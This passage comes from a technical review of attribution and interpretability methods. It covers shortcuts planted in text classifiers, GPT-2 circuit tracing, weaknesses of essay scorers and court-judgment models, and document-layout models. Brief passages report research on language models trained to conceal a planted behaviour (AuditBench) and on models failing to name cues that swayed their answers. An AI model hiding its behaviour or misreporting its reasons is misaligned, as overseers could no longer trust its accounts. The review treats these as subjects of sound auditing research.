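| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was one of the simplest. It scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, which contains one slope for each number in the token's embedding. Averaging the slopes instead ruins the method because positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, slopes of +3 and −3 average to zero, but their vector has a length of about 4.2. For the LSTM, gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and gradient times input did much better.

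Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With BERT, the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend gave the same precision as gradient times input, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. With the mask baseline, explaining probabilities instead of logits lowered the precision for single tokens from 0.71 to 0.48. For ordered pairs in long IMDb reviews, LIME's precision with BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but barely improved with 3,000.

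With the LSTM on IMDb reviews, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision was only 0.35 on the slightly harder token-in-context shortcut.

Each of these figures comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little. The length of a gradient also has no sign, so it can't show which label a token favours. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the protocol as important because it establishes what the model relies on, and words marked by human annotators can't do that. But precision is measured only on models that rely on the planted tokens, so a method that highlighted every unusual token would score well even though it would also raise false alarms about models that ignore those tokens.

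### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and asked whether explanations help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind. They tested only image models, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images from other classes. They counted a model as defective if this moved more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if this moved fewer than 10%.

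Heatmaps often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely heatmaps from integrated gradients matched an ideal one that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. The defective model's heatmaps scored 0.79 and the normal model's 0.77. On the hand X-rays, the scores were further apart, at 0.67 and 0.46. TCAV, the method based on concept activation vectors, produced no such false positives. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it had trouble detecting the blur.

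A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' explanations on such images and concluded that none of the methods revealed the defect. This is clear for TCAV, since the two models' scores for the ordinary medical concepts were statistically indistinguishable. It is less clear for heatmaps, because with three of the four heatmap methods the similarity between the two models was mostly below 0.4, which the researchers classed as weak. But that difference helps only a user who has a sound model to compare with and knows how much two sound models normally differ.

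They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told some participants about possible shortcuts beforehand. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
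| Gradient heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Without a warning, the heatmaps and TCAV still helped somewhat. Each lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is not low enough to count as a rejection, and left the normal model's at 4.

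*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that heatmaps respond to how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. It questions a well-known case in which a heatmap seemed to expose a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark.

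The closest experiment with text is much smaller. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted neutral adjectives, common first names or gendered pronouns in IMDb reviews. Nine graduate students each looked at reviews that BERT had misclassified and tried to identify the planted words. They knew that some words correlated with the label, but not which. They identified 31.6% of the planted words using integrated gradients. They identified only 3.7% when shown the training reviews that had most influenced each prediction, and mostly gave up early. They did best with a combination that highlights the important words within those influential reviews, but still identified only 47.0%. With nine students, the order of the two better methods could be due to chance.

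### An actor's name in 72 reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues planted a less artificial shortcut, the actor names mentioned at the start of this report. Software found the actors in IMDb reviews and replaced some of them with a "good" actor in positive reviews and a "bad" actor in negative ones. The researchers shortened each review to two sentences, usually around an actor's name, and trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of them. In the main experiment, 72 reviews contained the shortcut, which is about 0.3%. (The paper once prints 0.03%.)

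They trained four models, each with its own pair of actors, such as Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. For testing, they made three versions of every review, which differed only in the actor. The average accuracy was:

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, but the drop varied widely between actors. On negative reviews, Freeman's name cut accuracy from 80% to 56%, while Meryl Streep's cut it from 67% to 16%.

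When the shortcut was in 1% of the training reviews, the models relied on it almost completely and correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that named a "good" actor. At 0.1%, the effect depended on the actor. Freeman's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 54%, but Tom Hanks's name made no difference. Even when names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and agreed with the label only 80% of the time, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

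### Tracing the name by path patching

To find the parts of GPT-2 that process the name, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run a review containing the planted name and record the gap between the two logits.
2. Run the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and store the output of every attention head and perceptron.
3. Run the original review again, but replace the output of one component with its stored version. Let this change reach only chosen later parts of the network, and measure how far the gap moves.

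Suppose the gap is −1 with Sandler's name and +1 with a random name. If replacing the output of one head moves the gap from −1 to +0.2, that head accounts for 1.2 points of the 2-point difference. Restricting which components the change can reach separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components.

In one model, three heads in the last two layers had most of the direct effect on positive reviews with the "bad" actor. The strongest was head 2 of layer 11, followed by heads 10 and 6 of layer 10 (GPT-2 numbers its 12 layers from 0). Eshuijs and colleagues call these three label heads. The strongest one attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed harder towards a label. No perceptron had a significant direct effect.

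The researchers then repeated the procedure, letting each change reach only the label heads. This time the perceptrons mattered, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that perceptrons turn the name's tokens into features associated with that actor, and that the late heads use those features to push the output towards "positive" or "negative".

They describe this as deciding before the model has processed the whole review. The late heads run near the end of the computation, but GPT-2's attention is limited to the current and earlier positions, so the vector at a name can't contain information from the words after it. If a review says "Morgan Freeman" and later "dozed off", the push that a head reads from the name is the same as it would be without "dozed off".

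To check whether these components account for the shortcut, the researchers ran reviews with a random name but inserted the activations that the "bad" actor's name had produced along this route. On positive reviews, the actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, from 83.1%, and the inserted activations lowered it by 11.0 points, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the inserted activations raised it by 11.4, or 69% of the effect. The rest of the effect must come through other routes.

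Other models used different heads for the shortcut, though nearly always in the last three layers. The less often the name appeared in training, the more components the effect was spread over. With rare names, the strongest head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. Natural shortcuts that are similarly rare may be just as hard to trace.

### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output moves the gap between the logits by more than a threshold, and scores token $i$ as

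$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\; LD\big(x_i W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the final position $T$, where the model gives its answer, to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The vector $x_i$ is the head's input at token $i$, $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ is the matrix that the head applies to it, and $LD$ converts the result into a change in the gap. Suppose 60% of a head's attention is on "Sandler", where the change in the gap is −2, and 5% is on "gripping", where the change is +1. Multiplying each change by its share of attention gives scores of −1.2 and +0.05.

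The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each in two versions, one with the "bad" actor's name and one with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a larger absolute score. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted name outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. HTA and LIME both did better than integrated gradients. HTA also separated the two groups by a wider margin than LIME, so a user could more easily choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted. HTA needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

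This comparison gives HTA an advantage, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying how the same kind of model processes the same kind of shortcut. Integrated gradients might have done better with another baseline. The test is also easier than an audit, since it compares names only with other names. An auditor who doesn't suspect names has to pick out a name from all the words in a review.

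In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", which nobody had planted, HTA gave its highest score to "10", while LIME and integrated gradients gave the rating little weight. In another review, HTA gave its highest score to the last piece of "Tarantino". The name may be a natural shortcut, but only swapping it would confirm that. HTA can also mislead when a model gathers the sentiment of a sentence at the full stop, as Tigges and colleagues found, because it will highlight the full stop and not the words that the sentiment came from.

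In one model, disabling the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the names largely through those heads. Most of the remaining loss came from the "good" actor's name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, while the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8.

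### A small average that hides an effect

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reused the actor data to test a way of training classifiers that avoid shortcuts. The training data came in two parts. In one, the planted actor always agreed with the label, and in the other, 85% of the time. The method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a classifier for using relationships that differ between the parts. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT. Misleading names lowered accuracy by these amounts:

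| Training | Average drop | Freeman in negative reviews | Sandler in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 points | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| Penalty of 10 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| Penalty of 75 | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 100 | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The strongest penalty has the smallest average drop, but only because two effects partly cancel. Freeman's name still lowers accuracy considerably, while Sandler's name now raises accuracy on positive reviews because the classifier has started to treat it as evidence of a positive review. The average absolute effect is about 10 points with a penalty of 100 and about 6 with a penalty of 75. Grunenwald and colleagues recommend reporting the two classes separately. They suggest that DistilBERT may have learned stronger associations with one actor than the other before this training began.

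### Other planted tests from 2025 and 2026

Planted changes can also test whether attribution methods identify the right features in a sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran this test on GPT-2's sentiment predictions, using pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. Attribution located the edited sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79 when the edit inserted it, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when the edit deleted it. This makes sense for methods that divide credit among the features present in a text, because a deleted phrase leaves little to credit.

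*Would this change your answer?* (2026) planted a cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, and asked language models why they had given their answers. Before further training, the models never named the cue, whether or not it had influenced them. Opus, a stronger model that read the same transcripts, named the user's opinion as the cause every time. Neither did better than chance, because the opinion had made no difference in half of the cases. Opus would have scored perfectly on a test without those cases.

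For classifiers that read both text and images, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports that its method flagged every planted image shortcut it was tested on and raised no false alarms. The researchers first removed the cases in which the classifier had not followed the shortcut, which makes the correct answers certain but probably also removes the hardest cases.

### Whether planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

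Most planted shortcuts are single words or names, which suit methods that score words. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants subtler shortcuts of adjustable strength, for example by rewriting one label's reviews in the style of Shakespeare. A heatmap of such a review might highlight "hark" and a dozen other words, and the user would have to notice what they have in common. Bastings and colleagues restricted their tests to particular words partly for this reason.

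Planted shortcuts also tend to be stronger than natural ones. In a second experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues had to strengthen the link between gender and profession in real biographies considerably before classifiers relied on it. They selected biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% or 80% of the time, and then made a quarter of the training labels wrong, because the vocabulary of each profession otherwise predicted the label too well. When the link was reversed, ordinary classifiers trained on this data averaged 28% on pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58% on dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. A natural shortcut therefore seems most dangerous where the legitimate evidence is weak. Bastings and colleagues' protocol creates an extreme version of this, since the legitimate evidence in a planted text does not help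 predict the label.

The way researchers plant something can make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference alone revealed the topic, and an AI agent that could see it identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. The actor experiment probably has less of this problem, because over 99% of its training reviews contained no planted name. The same comparison would more likely reveal that the model was trained on film reviews than that it had learned something about Sandler.

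*AuditBench* (2026) tested 56 language models, each with a planted behaviour that it was trained not to admit. An automated investigator had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations, so a method's success rate on planted cases also depends on how they were planted. The investigator did best with tools that only send prompts to the model, and some tools that worked well on their own didn't help it.

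Researchers can instead use a natural shortcut that they already know about and can confirm by editing the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with the ratings that some IMDb reviewers include in their text. Replacing each rating $r$ with $10-r$ reversed 34% of BERT's predictions, so BERT relied on them. Integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the five most important tokens in 78% of the reviews, and the best method that also used the training data did so in 99%. Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic, which is computed only from the training data, had no ratings in its top five but some in its top ten. However, all 100 test reviews contained a rating, and the researchers were looking for one. A rating such as "8/10" is also a shortcut only if the classifier is supposed to judge the prose.

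## What classifiers of posts, essays and court cases rely on

A long document often contains text that reveals where it came from, such as the header of a newsgroup post or the standard opening of a court document. If documents from different sources tend to have different labels, a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the subject. This is harder to notice in a long document, because the words that reveal the source may be a handful among thousands.

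### Reading and scoring long texts

BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time. The simplest solution is to cut off the rest of a longer document, but then the classifier can't rely on that text, and an explanation covers only the beginning. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead splits each document into packets of up to 512 tokens. A version of BERT trained on legal text processes each packet, and further layers combine the results into one vector for the document. Every word can then affect the prediction, but BERT can't use words in one packet to interpret words in another.

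Scoring a 3,000-token document by occlusion takes 3,001 runs and produces a heatmap too long for most people to read in full. Long documents also contain repeated information. Suppose two paragraphs describe the same police beating and either is enough for the label "violation". Deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of 0.

Santosh and colleagues calculate token scores with integrated gradients and combine them into one score per paragraph:

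$$s_P = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} a_i^2}{\sqrt{n_P}}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $n_P$ is the number of tokens in paragraph $P$. Squaring favours paragraphs with a few very influential words. If a paragraph has 100 tokens that each score 0.1, its total is 0.1. A paragraph of 25 tokens in which one scores 1 and the others 0 gets 0.2, although its token scores add up to only a tenth as much. Squaring also removes the signs, so the paragraph score shows how much a passage matters but not which label it supports.

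To find out what a classifier relies on across many documents, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, add up attention weights. A word's importance for a label is

$$I(w,l) = \frac{A(w,l)}{f(w)+\gamma}$$

Here $A(w,l)$ is the total attention on word $w$ in the training documents that the model gives label $l$, $f(w)$ is how often the word occurs in the training data, and $\gamma$ is 1,000. Dividing by $f(w)$ keeps words like "the" from topping the list, and $\gamma$ does the same for very rare words. With $\gamma$, a name that occurs 3 times with a total attention of 2.4 scores 0.002 instead of 0.8.

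They applied this to a BERT-based classifier of news articles averaging 827 tokens. The top four words for "business" were "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts". The researchers checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*.

Another version of the classifier had ten attention units, each of which had to focus on different words so that it would represent a concept. For business articles, a unit for company names had a weight of 0.173 and a unit for places had 0.086. The word "Boston" ranked high in both units, so this division makes it look less important than it was.

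Shi and colleagues call these relationships causal, but they show only that high-attention words predict the model's labels, not that the model relies on them. A simple classifier that used only the five words with the most attention in each article agreed with the original model 84% of the time.

### Newsgroup posts about religion

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to sort posts from two online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" by the words they contained. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters.

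Since the held-out posts had the same headers and authors, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject for a further test. They also trained a second classifier on posts from which they had manually removed many of the words that wouldn't generalise:

| Classifier | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

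Anyone choosing by accuracy on posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on web pages. The shortcut explains only part of the original classifier's drop, because the cleaned one also lost almost 20 points. That loss probably occurred because web pages differ from posts in other ways or because some unsuitable words remained.

The researchers then showed explanations from both classifiers to online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Most chose the classifier that did better on web pages. More of them did so when an algorithm had selected documents that covered many important words than when the documents were random.

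In another experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts with explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person. Five new people then repeated the process for each of the ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words, 174 of which were marked by at least half of the workers.

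The workers' agreement suggests that people need little training to recognise irrelevant words in this task. The task may be unusually easy, though, because "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with God.

### Essay scores that survive shuffling

Essay scorers return a number instead of a category, and developers usually judge them by how well they agree with human raters. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

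$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human scored $i$ and the model scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated scores. A two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, examined three neural scorers with kappas of 0.74 to 0.78 on essays by high-school students. They scored each word with integrated gradients and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. The BERT-based scorer kept 95% of its original kappa with a quarter of the words deleted, and the other two kept 95% with more deleted. Singla and colleagues conclude that 30% to 50% of the words determine an essay's score.

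Shuffling the essays' sentences changed the scores by 10% for one model and by 2% and 3% for the others, and about half of the changed scores went up. Two professional raters said the shuffled essays should get lower scores, often commenting that they couldn't understand them.

Singla and colleagues' claim that the scorers ignore word order and context is too strong for the model whose scores changed by 10%, since a model that ignored order entirely would have given the same scores. The training data also did little to make the models learn about organisation. None of the training essays had its sentences in random order, and students who organise an essay well probably also choose better words, so a scorer can predict the human score from the words alone.

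Small additions, by contrast, could have large effects. Singla and colleagues searched for short sequences of words that would change the score of almost any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one model's scores on one question by an average of half the scale. The best three-word additions raised the scores of 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the model and question.

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues tested five scorers on essays with up to 25% of their length altered. They added song lyrics, false statements and unrelated Wikipedia sentences, deleted conclusions and introduced grammatical errors. One older scorer, which used hand-designed features, gave about 80% of the altered essays higher scores than the originals, but an LSTM gave lower scores to 91% of the essays with added text.

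Added text raised scores more often when it made the essay longer. With additions at the start, the share of essays that gained was about 12 percentage points higher than when the researchers kept the total length the same. The extra length, regardless of content, may also explain why adding "the world is flat" raised scores in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020).

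Kabra and colleagues also submitted computer-generated nonsense full of obscure words. The BERT-based scorer gave it an average of 26.2 out of 30 on one question and 53 out of 60 on another. By their own figures, three of the five models gave the nonsense at least 60% of the available range, though they write that almost all did.

Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that 92% gave an essay a lower score after song lyrics were added, and 69% did so after its sentences were shuffled. They then retrained the scoring models on altered essays with appropriately reduced scores, but this helped only marginally.

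Singla and colleagues built detectors that send suspicious essays to a human, without changing the scorers. One detector looks for unusually high word scores, because the added trigger words scored about three times as high as ordinary words. It correctly classified 94% of the test essays, including essays with triggers it had not seen in training. But half of the test essays contained triggers. If only 1 in 1,000 real essays did, most of the essays it flagged would contain no triggers.

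### Language models as graders

Large language models can grade essays from written instructions without training on scored examples, so they have less opportunity to learn the habits of a particular set of raters. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models may have relied less on length than the earlier results might suggest, since the rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for the median model, compared with 0.73 for human raters.

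The models also avoided the ends of the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the humans, and essays that humans had given a 6 averaged 4.00. Rangel and Davalos tried to correct this by using 100 human-scored essays to learn where each point on the human scale should begin:

| Basis for the score | Kappa with human scores |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, uncorrected | 0.604 |
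| Three best models, corrected | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, corrected | 0.688 |
| Three best models and length, corrected | 0.758 |
| A second human rater | 0.745 |

A program that only counts words agreed more closely with the human raters than any open-weight model did. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without correction, but on only 50 essays, so its true value could be from about 0.59 to 0.85.

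Using length to score essays brings the scores closer to the human ones, but it also lets students gain points by writing more. Whether that is a flaw depends on why raters prefer long essays. They may be rewarding fuller arguments, which take more words, or length itself. Checking whether raters give higher scores to essays lengthened without added content would help distinguish the two.

Many grading systems also give separate scores for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested whether 25 open-weight models of up to about 10 billion parameters treat such criteria separately. Another language model rewrote good answers from an English test so that they were bad on one criterion, and two trained raters confirmed which one. The average difference in activations between the good and bad versions gave a direction for each criterion. If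 a model treats the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction to its activations for an answer with bad grammar should raise the score more than adding the vocabulary direction.

The direction matching a criterion had an advantage of only 0.007 points over the others, less than 2% of its effect. The directions for different criteria mostly had the same general effect on the score, so such a model's marks on different criteria might not reflect separate judgements. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores correlated only modestly with human ones (median 0.41). Human raters may do something similar, since a good overall impression can raise every mark they give.

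Whether a grader should respond to spelling depends on the test. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a scorer built on language models barely changed its scores until about a third of the characters were wrong. Its developers wanted this so that students wouldn't worry about spelling. By contrast, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that open-weight models consistently gave lower marks than human raters for grammar and conventions. It suggests that human raters make allowances for a writer's background, which the models had no information about.

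This strictness can disadvantage people writing in a second language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that informal or non-native phrasing lowered the essay scores given by Llama and Qwen models. Such phrasing had little effect on scores for mathematics answers, but the models gave nearly all of those answers close to full marks anyway. Older scorers are not necessarily fairer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that both a traditional scorer and language models differed from human raters on essays by English-language learners, with larger gaps overall for the traditional scorer.

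*Beyond Agreement* (2024) describes a way to test these responses one at a time by editing essays in both directions, for instance by adding errors or correcting them all, and by making the vocabulary simpler or more complex. Correcting every error while keeping the argument would show how many points the essay had lost because of errors.

### Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated people's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Santosh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict its decisions from the section of each judgment that sets out the facts. Court staff write this section and can revise it until the decision is final, so its wording may already reflect the outcome.

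One dataset had a more obvious problem. In its training set, 2,608 of the 3,549 cases labelled "non-violation" were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether a violation had occurred. Nearly all of these began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information was in an earlier section, which the dataset left out. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the non-violation cases and 17% of the violation cases. Inserting it into the facts of a violation case could reverse a trained model's prediction.

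Paragraph numbers also reflected this difference. Admissible cases had an earlier section, so the first paragraph number in their facts was higher. This number averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases. When Santosh and colleagues removed the numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 fell from 81 to 51, about what guessing would give. A model trained without the numbers reached 83. It evidently used other features to predict the label, but its score doesn't show whether they were better, since the word "represented" was still in the text.

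To find such words, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. They removed the words the trees used, trained new trees and repeated the process. One of the researchers, a legal expert on the court, then decided which of the collected words were irrelevant. The irrelevant words for this dataset included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "practising".

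The expert counted a word as relevant if it could be used by itself in legal reasoning. Some of the resulting choices are debatable, and a second expert might have made different ones. The expert judged "religious" irrelevant because the legally important word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". On another task, the list of irrelevant words included "detained", which seems relevant to whether a state has violated someone's right to liberty.

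Santosh and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the listed words, the length of the document and the identity of the accused state. They used adversarial training, in which extra networks called discriminators try to recover this information from the model's internal vector for the document:

$$\min_{F,\,C}\; L\big(C(F(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L\big(D_k(F(x)),\,y_k\big)$$

$F$ turns document $x$ into a vector, $C$ predicts the outcome $y$ from it, and each discriminator $D_k$ predicts one unwanted property $y_k$. $L$ is the prediction error, and $\lambda_k$ sets the weight of each property. The discriminators learn to reduce their errors, while $F$ learns to increase them and still let $C$ predict $y$.

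The researchers compared the paragraphs that mattered most to the model with those legal experts had marked as relevant. If an expert had marked five paragraphs, they took the model's top five and counted the matches. The table shows this overlap and the F1 score for three tasks: predicting whether the court found any violation, predicting which articles of the convention it found violated, and predicting the violated articles when the model is also given the articles the applicant had invoked.

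| Model | Any violation: overlap | F1 | Which articles: overlap | F1 | Articles invoked known: overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 28.2% | – | 36.7% | – | 36.7% | – |
| Original | 29.7% | 81.2 | 40.1% | 58.8 | 41.4% | 68.2 |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 82.7 | 41.9% | 58.4 | 41.9% | 67.3 |
| Also trained to ignore the other properties | 34.5% | 81.5 | 46.0% | 58.1 | 44.9% | 69.3 |

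On the first task, the original model's overlap with the expert was hardly better than chance, despite an F1 of 81. Adversarial training raised the overlap slightly on all three tasks and changed the F1 by about two points at most. On the third task, the improvement over the model without paragraph numbers was not statistically significant. Even the best model disagreed with the experts about more than half of the paragraphs.

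Some of this disagreement may come from integrated gradients rather than the model. Inserting "represented" into cases given to the retrained model would test more directly whether it had learned to ignore the word.

Adversarial training also doesn't change the labels, which group inadmissible cases with those that the court dismissed on the merits. Ruling a case inadmissible doesn't mean that the court found the state had respected the applicant's rights, but a model that separates inadmissible cases from the rest is partly doing what it was trained to do. Santosh and colleagues recommend recording the two kinds of case separately. The dataset for their other two tasks contains only admissible cases, which removes this shortcut before training begins.

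## Text, layout and image in models that read scanned pages

The court-case classifiers received clean text, but a scanned invoice reaches a computer as pixels. A model can use the invoice's words, their positions and the look of the page, and any of these can contain a shortcut. For instance, a number stamped in the margin may reveal a page's type through its digits, its position or its typeface.

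### How a LayoutLM-type model reads a page

On a form, the value for "Passport ID:" is usually to the right of that label or below it. Word order alone doesn't capture this, so *LayoutLM* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave BERT the coordinates of every word. An optical character recognition (OCR) program first finds the words and draws a box around each. LayoutLM rescales the box's coordinates to between 0 and 1,000, looks up a learned vector for each coordinate and adds these vectors to the word's own.

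Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *LayoutLMv3*, combined this kind of text input with an image of the whole page. The vector for token $i$ is

$$t_i = E_{word}(w_i) + E_{order}(i) + E_{box}(b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the token, $i$ is its place in the OCR program's output, and $b_i$ holds the position, width and height of the box. All the words in one segment of text share a box. The model also shrinks the page image to 224 × 224 pixels, cuts it into 196 square patches and computes a vector for each. The transformer receives up to 512 text tokens and the 196 patches as one sequence, so attention can move information between a word and any part of the image. On a letter-sized page, each pixel covers about a millimetre. The patches can therefore show columns, tables and stamps, but hardly any legible text.

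Huang and colleagues trained the model on 11 million page images from IIT-CDIP, an archive of documents that lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to make public. They hid 30% of the text tokens and about 40% of each image, then trained the model to predict the missing parts and, for each visible word, whether the matching image patch was hidden.

A developer can then fine-tune such a model for several tasks:

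- **Classifying a page.** The model gives the whole page one label. The usual dataset is RVL-CDIP, which has 400,000 scanned pages of 16 types, such as letter, budget and invoice.
- **Labelling fields.** The model labels every word. In the FUNSD dataset of 199 scanned forms, the labels are question, answer, header and other. In SROIE, a set of receipts, they are company, date, address and total.
- **Answering a question.** The model receives a question along with the page and predicts at which word the answer starts and at which it ends.

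Layout and image inputs seem to help most on forms. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 64.7 on the forms in FUNSD for BERT, which uses only the text, and 88.1 for LayoutLMv3. On RVL-CDIP, the models' accuracies were 89.7% and 94.1%. Some of the difference may come from LayoutLMv3's training on millions of scanned pages.

### Separate scores for a word and its position

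*DocXEval* adapts 13 attribution methods to these models. For LayoutLMv3, most of them give each image patch one score and each word separate scores for its text, its place in the reading order and its bounding box. Field labelling needs a full set of scores for every word's label, so a form with 179 words has 179 explanations.

A full-length input consists of more than a million numbers, which the framework groups by word and by patch. The groups differ in size. A word with one token has 768 numbers for its text, and a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours also has 768, but a word with three tokens has 2,304. To keep larger groups from getting higher scores because of their size, Saifullah and colleagues scale each total:

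$$a_k = \frac{n_{\min}}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} a_i$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of values in group $k$ and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If a word's three tokens score 0.2 each, the word gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. This is a drawback for auditors because tokenizers split unusual strings such as names and serial numbers into many pieces. A serial number whose six pieces contribute 1.2 in total would look no more important than an ordinary word that contributes 0.2.

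Each kind of input also needs its own baseline. Saifullah and colleagues tried every combination of several candidates, such as a mask token for text and an average or random image for the page. They replaced 10% to 80% of the groups at random with each combination's baselines and chose the combination that lowered the model's performance least. For LayoutLMv3, that was the mask token for text, a vector of zeros for position and the average image for the page.

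They reason that every candidate removes information, so a larger drop probably means the altered page looks unlike anything in the training data. But a candidate could also cause a smaller drop because it removes less information. An average page image, for example, may still have the usual margins and text area.

### Thirteen methods and seventeen measures

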